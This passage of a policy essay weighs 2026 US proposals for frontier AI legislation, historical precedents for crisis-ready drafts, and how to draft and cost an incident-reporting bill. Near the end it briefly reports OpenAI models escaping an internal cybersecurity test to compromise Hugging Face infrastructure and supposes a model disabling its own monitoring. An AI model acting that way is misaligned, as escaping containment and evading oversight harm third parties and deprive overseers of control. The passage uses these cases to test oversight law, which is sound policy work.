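The two views are similar, since an orphaned policy is mostly a policy without positioning. They differ on how much writing remains to be done, which by December 2026 depended on the subject. For audits, incident reports and the testing of advanced models, Congress had several competing bills, and California, New York and Illinois had passed their own. Safety groups were also working on details such as who should do the checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes that the government do it at first,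 because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. Some of the orphaned policies had been partly taken up. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and under the White House accord companies agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, though without any promise about antitrust law.

The premise that safety advocates have nothing ready was therefore out of date for ordinary regulation of AI companies. But nobody seemed to have written a detailed plan for some of the emergency measures on the 2025 list, such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents, so the premise was still fairly accurate for those.

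### Two bills and the test of readiness

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 nearly passes the test. Its sponsors wrote it before most of the incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with a developer's size, including published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. These requirements make clear what companies must do, but the cost to them and to the government is less clear. Critics had also attacked the longer June draft for seven weeks, and Obernolte and Trahan had responded to some of the criticism by leaving most of that draft out of the July bill.

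The bill is more vulnerable to technical objections. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which relies on many of the same tools as the bill, and found that its most important requirements depended on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. If auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a law requiring the audit will produce a report but do little to improve safety. The sponsors can answer that methods tend to improve once somebody has to use them. Truman approved work on the Super despite a much larger technical gap, but he was ordering research, and a law that companies have to obey needs to be more precise.

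In July the bill had a Republican author, Obernolte, in a Republican House. By December Trahan had made it stronger by the standards of safety advocates. Obernolte, the person best placed to bring it to Trump, was still talking to her but had not formally joined the new version.

The SAFE AI Act came too late for the incidents that prompted the debate, so one can judge it only as preparation for the next opening. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to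 halt a model almost at once.

The bill was still a discussion draft and had not yet met serious objections. It was the only one of the three bills with a formal Republican supporter, Maloy. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections should help it get a hearing in 2027, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

There are also draft treaties. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that began before ChatGPT's release, but it concerns human rights and democracy and largely excludes national security. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would cap the size of training runs and monitor AI chips to check compliance. This is far more than Fermi and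 Rabi offered in 1949, but it depends on the United States and China agreeing to it, and neither government seems to have taken it up. In that way it resembles the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, which was excellently drafted but included no means of persuading Stalin to accept it.

### Money and access

Sherman counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in 2026 and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. The lobbyist figure probably includes people who lobby on AI for hospitals, universities and safety groups, so it isn't a count of opponents. The two sides are easier to compare by their election money. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It is a network of political committees that favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action,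 which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Going by those figures, industry appears to have had several times as much money as the safety side, but it was not all on one side. The largest gift to the safety side came from an AI company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, and a year later OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

In the clearest case of influence in 2026, Trump postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity that he had planned to sign on 21 May. He said he disliked parts of it, and he reportedly made the decision after telephone calls with his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts had asked companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June asked for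 30 days, and compliance was voluntary (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Safety advocates still welcomed it. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told NOTUS that it was "an immense shift" from a White House that had spent the past year rejecting AI safety as a concern.

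## Whether AI safety advocates should prepare for a crisis, and how

The AI incidents of 2026 had led to no federal safety law by early December. This could mean that safety advocates need better plans for the next crisis, or that they rely too much on crises and should spend the time persuading people instead. People who work on AI policy have made both arguments, mostly with examples from outside nuclear history.

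### The bank rescue of 2008 and two other precedents

Sherman's best-known example is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the $700 billion bank rescue of October 2008. Sherman writes that Congress built it largely around a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

The Treasury had prepared for the 2008 financial crisis, but in the spring its plan was only a memo. Three Treasury officials, Jester, Nason and Norton, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to work out options with the Federal Reserve. Swagel (2009), who wrote the memo with a colleague, says it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. It proposed a $500 billion fund and listed four ways to use it: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with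 a government guarantee. Paulson did not take it to Congress because his staff expected a refusal and feared that asking might set off the panic they wanted to prevent.

The U.S. Treasury's three-page *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) came later. It covers mortgages and securities issued up to 17 September 2008, and the Treasury sent it to Congress on 20 September, so someone was still drafting it that week.

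Paulson's preferred option, buying mortgage assets, then turned out to be the wrong one. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, share prices fell almost 9 percent that day, and an amended version passed on 3 October. Within days Treasury officials decided they could not organise auctions for more than 20,000 different mortgage securities in time, and they bought shares in the banks instead. They could switch because the final law let Paulson buy any financial instrument he thought necessary for stability, and because share purchases had been on the memo's list since the spring. Swagel thinks that if Paulson had asked for share purchases at the start, no House Republican would have voted for them.

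The short text also caused problems. It barred every court and agency from reviewing the Secretary's decisions, and Congress responded by adding several layers of oversight. Swagel later called the sparseness of the three pages a communications mistake. The rescue is therefore good evidence for working through several options early and asking for broad authority, but much weaker evidence for keeping a short bill ready.

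Sherman also cites the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. The commission had recommended a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and in Sherman's account, the 2022 law that did so drew heavily on the commission's work. But Congress passed that law fifteen months after the hack became public, and in the meantime a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline, so the law can't be attributed to SolarWinds alone.

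The remaining example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sherman says that older surveillance proposals became its core, but does not compare either law's text with the earlier proposals, so it is hard to tell how much of each law came from them. The Patriot Act is also an awkward model, because Congress argued for years over powers it had granted in a hurry, and in 2015 it ended one of the most disputed uses of them, the bulk collection of telephone records.

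Sherman acknowledges that all three laws grew out of relationships inside the government. Paulson ran the Treasury, and members of Congress sat on the Solarium Commission. These cases give officials a good reason to prepare, but they don't show that an outside group with a draft will get it adopted.

### Agreements drafted before a disaster

The Chatham House report that Sherman cites is about international agreements, not Congress. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States and China will not accept binding rules in ordinary times, but that a crisis could briefly change this. They want governments to keep "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. Their example is the 2016 deal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. Countries concluded it fairly quickly because an American-led draft had existed for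 years.

The authors think governments should settle the main obligations and terms of such a draft beforehand, officials should be able to add or drop parts to suit the crisis, and existing bodies should be able to enforce it. They don't expect every crisis to help. They think the most promising kind would have an obvious cause, hurt all the major powers about equally, and fall in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. The financial crisis of 2008 came close to meeting these conditions. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count but produced little lasting international machinery, partly because governments disputed its origin and blamed each other.

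An essay on the website The Option Space reaches similar conclusions from nuclear accidents. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to no treaty, since the harm stayed inside one country. But the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and operators around the world copied it after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts, lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. Having such an institution does not guarantee a treaty, however. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

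These authors picked famous cases and worked backwards, so their conditions are best treated as hypotheses, but they deserve some credit for including disasters that changed little. The condition about shared harm also fits the 1963 test ban.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that international negotiations were too slow during the simulated crisis. Governments also depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. Having a draft treaty ready would help with the delay but not with the lack of information.

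Whittlestone gives more modest advice in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an opinion piece for Transformer. Because political interest in AI safety rises and falls, Whittlestone suggests writing blueprints now for rules that only a more willing government would adopt. Whittlestone also suggests making better arguments for safety policy and looking for measures that reduce AI risk while serving an existing government goal, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. An organisation that did all three would lose fairly little if the crisis never came.

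### Will a crisis help the people waiting for it?

People in AI safety often talk about "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters that would alert the public before a much larger one. One campaigner for a pause in AI development calls hoping for one a fantasy of gaining support without working for it. In the campaigner's scenario, an AI system that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have accepted another explanation or stopped following the story. The campaigner concludes that a disaster will help only to the extent that advocates have already taught people to understand it, and that hoping for one is both callous and lazy.

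This argument works better against waiting for a crisis than against preparing for one. One reader replied that advocates can get ready for "windows of opportunity" without wishing for anybody's death, and the campaigner mostly agreed. The remaining disagreement is about how to spend people's time. Sherman would build relationships with congressional staff and agency officials, while the campaigner would recruit volunteers, collect signatures and argue with strangers. The hydrogen bomb decision offers little evidence about which approach is better, because the public had almost no chance to take part in it.

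Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that a useful shock will come. Safeguards may stop small harms and leave only large ones caused by determined attackers. Near misses seldom make headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually to look like an emergency. Officials could also misread a shock. After an AI-enabled cyberattack, they might tighten the rules for power companies without considering the AI model. A deepfake scandal or a wave of layoffs would bring in groups with different priorities, such as labour unions. Leicht also suspects that the first big shock will settle everyone's position, so later ones will matter less.

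At least one other group is already preparing for a financial crisis in AI. *After the AI Crash* (2026) asks lawmakers to debate reforms before AI investments collapse. These include curbs on opaque debt and distorting subsidies, and prosecutions for fraud. If the next AI crisis starts in the financial markets, the people with a finished plan will want to talk about debt, and a safety group with an excellent draft plan for containing models could find nobody interested.

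The events of 2026 count against part of Leicht's case. The summer's incidents were fairly close to what he means by near misses, yet they led to months of coverage and several serious bills. Three openings in four years also make it hard to believe there will be only one chance. His point about tracing the cause holds up better. Everyone knew AI was responsible because the companies announced it, which a criminal using a stolen model would not do.

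He recommends investing in ways to identify AI's part in a disaster, and forming alliances with groups that care about other harms. Some of this alliance-building had happened by September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders signed by groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave stronger state laws in place. The letter doesn't specify an agency or a price, so it would fail the readiness test as a plan. It is more useful as a minimum standard for judging other people's drafts.

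### Plans that fit the wrong crisis

Leicht warns about early plans by comparing them to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France finished in 1938 along its border with Germany. The Germans went around them through the Ardennes in 1940. The comparison makes his point clear enough, though it is a little unfair because the line did discourage a direct assault and the French army failed elsewhere.

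A recent example from AI policy is California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1, which it released only months after the veto. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken another act of the legislature.

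They would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition as the technology changes. Wilkinson and colleagues want removable parts for much the same reason, and the bank rescue worked as well as it did because the law was broader than the plan behind it. However, a bill this flexible may be harder to pass, because legislators distrust broad powers. Winter and Bullock note that earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and that its sponsors probably added the fixed sum to reassure smaller companies.

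Having no plan also risks producing a policy that fits the crisis badly. According to an article in Lawfare, some members of the administration floated very restrictive licensing for new models after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, went a long way toward endorsing it. The article also notes that some protections take too long to improvise. Nobody can develop vaccines or stockpile equipment in the week after an outbreak, however good the legislation is.

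### Building the government's capacity first

Winter and Bullock offer a way to prepare without guessing which crisis will come. They want the government to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on being able to regulate well later. In practice this means:

- requiring developers to report on their models and, after that, to undergo audits;
- protecting employees who warn the government about serious dangers;
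- giving CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, a legal mandate and more money;
- hiring technical experts before the government needs them;
- helping companies protect their models from theft.

They argue that these measures would be useful in almost any future and would burden the industry very little. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finalized would have required about five companies to each send the government roughly one email every few months.

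Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that a government with more tools will find more excuses to use them. They respond by proposing oversight by elected officials and choosing tools that are hard to abuse. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers. During a contract dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026, they thought the government was using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company. Omitting wider emergency powers makes their proposal more credible, but it also leaves a gap, because in a real emergency somebody may have to order a company to stop.

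They are less convincing on cost. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some good effect would justify the money many times over, given how much is at stake. That argument could justify almost any programme, so it doesn't help an agency head choose between two of them. They also don't define a clear trigger for firmer rules. They accept that such rules could become necessary once serious dangers appear, but they published in April 2026, before most of the year's incidents, and readers could disagree about whether the events of the summer met that condition.

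The nuclear cases support preparing for a crisis in one respect. Strauss's detection flights helped create the policy opening of 1949, although he had no weapons plan ready when it came.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 1949 a handful of officials and scientists debated the hydrogen bomb in secret, which made access to the president extremely valuable. AI policy is mostly debated in public. Congressional committees hold hearings, dozens of organisations sign letters, and a persuasive outsider can reach legislators through their voters. But AI companies hold the secrets. According to the ARI letter, neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful view of what unreleased models can do, so a well-connected AI executive may know more than the president's advisers. Truman's advisers also lacked facts, but no private company was withholding them.

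The government also owned the weapons, so when Truman approved more plutonium, he was directing an agency that already had the sites and contractors. He did not need penalties, inspections or an appeals process. An AI law has to make private companies do things they might prefer not to, and they can challenge it in court. Safety advocates therefore have more to write than Nitze or the Joint Chiefs did, and a vague text will hurt their cause more.

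The education act is a better guide to passing a federal AI law than the hydrogen bomb, which Truman could decide on alone. An AI law needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and a president willing to sign it. More people can therefore block a proposal, but advocates who lose in Washington can also turn to a state legislature, an option that scientists who lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb did not have. AI safety advocates did this in California with some success.

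A treaty to limit AI would need China's agreement, much as Fermi and Rabi's pledge not to build the Super needed Moscow's. A domestic rule on audits or incident reports would not, although opponents can still claim that it helps Chinese companies catch up. Such a rule would also create an office with a budget and a staff who would defend it, and in that respect it resembles the building plans more than the pledge did.

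The shocks also differ, because those of 1949 and 1957 were a rival's successes, while the incidents of 2026 were failures by American companies. The closest precedent for the 2026 incidents is probably Three Mile Island.

### What an incident-reporting bill would need

The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rule is easier to prepare than its audit rule because it does not depend on tests that nobody has invented yet. Advocates can also test it against a real case. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI informed the public and the European regulator.

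The text would have to cover that event, which is harder than it sounds. California's SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A rule about products on sale would miss it too, because the models were in an internal test. A usable clause might read:

> A covered developer shall report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within 72 hours of discovery, any event in which one of its models, released or unreleased, enters a computer system without the system owner's permission.

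The 72 hours come from the 2022 law on cyberattacks. This clause covers the July incident, but it would not cover a model that switched off its own monitoring without leaving the company's network, so the bill needs another trigger for that case. Advocates can test a draft against twenty such cases in an afternoon, and should do so before a crisis.

The cost depends mostly on who counts as a covered developer. Suppose the rule applies to five companies, each files 20 reports a year, and each report takes 100 hours of work at $200 an hour. The companies would pay

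5 × 20 × 100 × $200 = $2 million a year.

An office of 40 people at $250,000 each would cost the government another $10 million. These figures are invented, but they show how much the total depends on which companies the definition covers. If a careless definition brought in 500 companies that reported as often, their costs would rise to $200 million, and each official would have 250 reports to read a year instead of two or three. An agency should be able to update the definition, as Winter and Bullock suggest, but the bill could cap the number of companies so that Congress knows how much the law could cost.

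A bill limited to reporting would draw expert objections from companies, states and safety groups. Companies would worry about leaks. When the Biden administration proposed its reporting rule, OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the principle but stressed secure handling of the information, so the bill should say who may read the reports and which parts become public. States would want to keep their own laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but there is little reason for a reporting bill to do the same. Safety groups would complain that reports alone don't prevent anything. They are right, and the sponsors should say so rather than promise more.

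The bill also needs a way to deal with companies that disobey. Legislators considered stronger measures in 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Neither power would help much if a company kept quiet and nobody found out.

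A company that cares only about money will report if

fine × chance of discovery > gain from hiding the incident.

If hiding an incident is worth $40 million in sales and the chance of discovery is one in four, a fine has to exceed $160 million to deter it. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Protecting employees who speak up would help raise the chance of discovery, and raising it to one in two would halve the necessary fine. SB 53's protection for such employees covers only those who work on catastrophic risks. Victims such as Hugging Face could also report break-ins, which would give the government a source outside the company, much as air sampling did for Soviet tests.

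Advocates would still need a sponsor, who would have to be Obernolte or another Republican with access to Trump. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*) might reassure Republicans who worry about the industry. The Senate may also be open to reporting requirements alone. In late September, senators proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

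A bill limited to incident reports would be a small request, like the Joint Chiefs' first one on the Super. Trump has accepted voluntary audits, so he might sign it more readily than a bill creating a power to block new models. The Chiefs were in a position to ask for more within weeks. Safety advocates would need someone in the Commerce Department, or on the committees that oversee it, who could use the first year's reports to argue for further measures.
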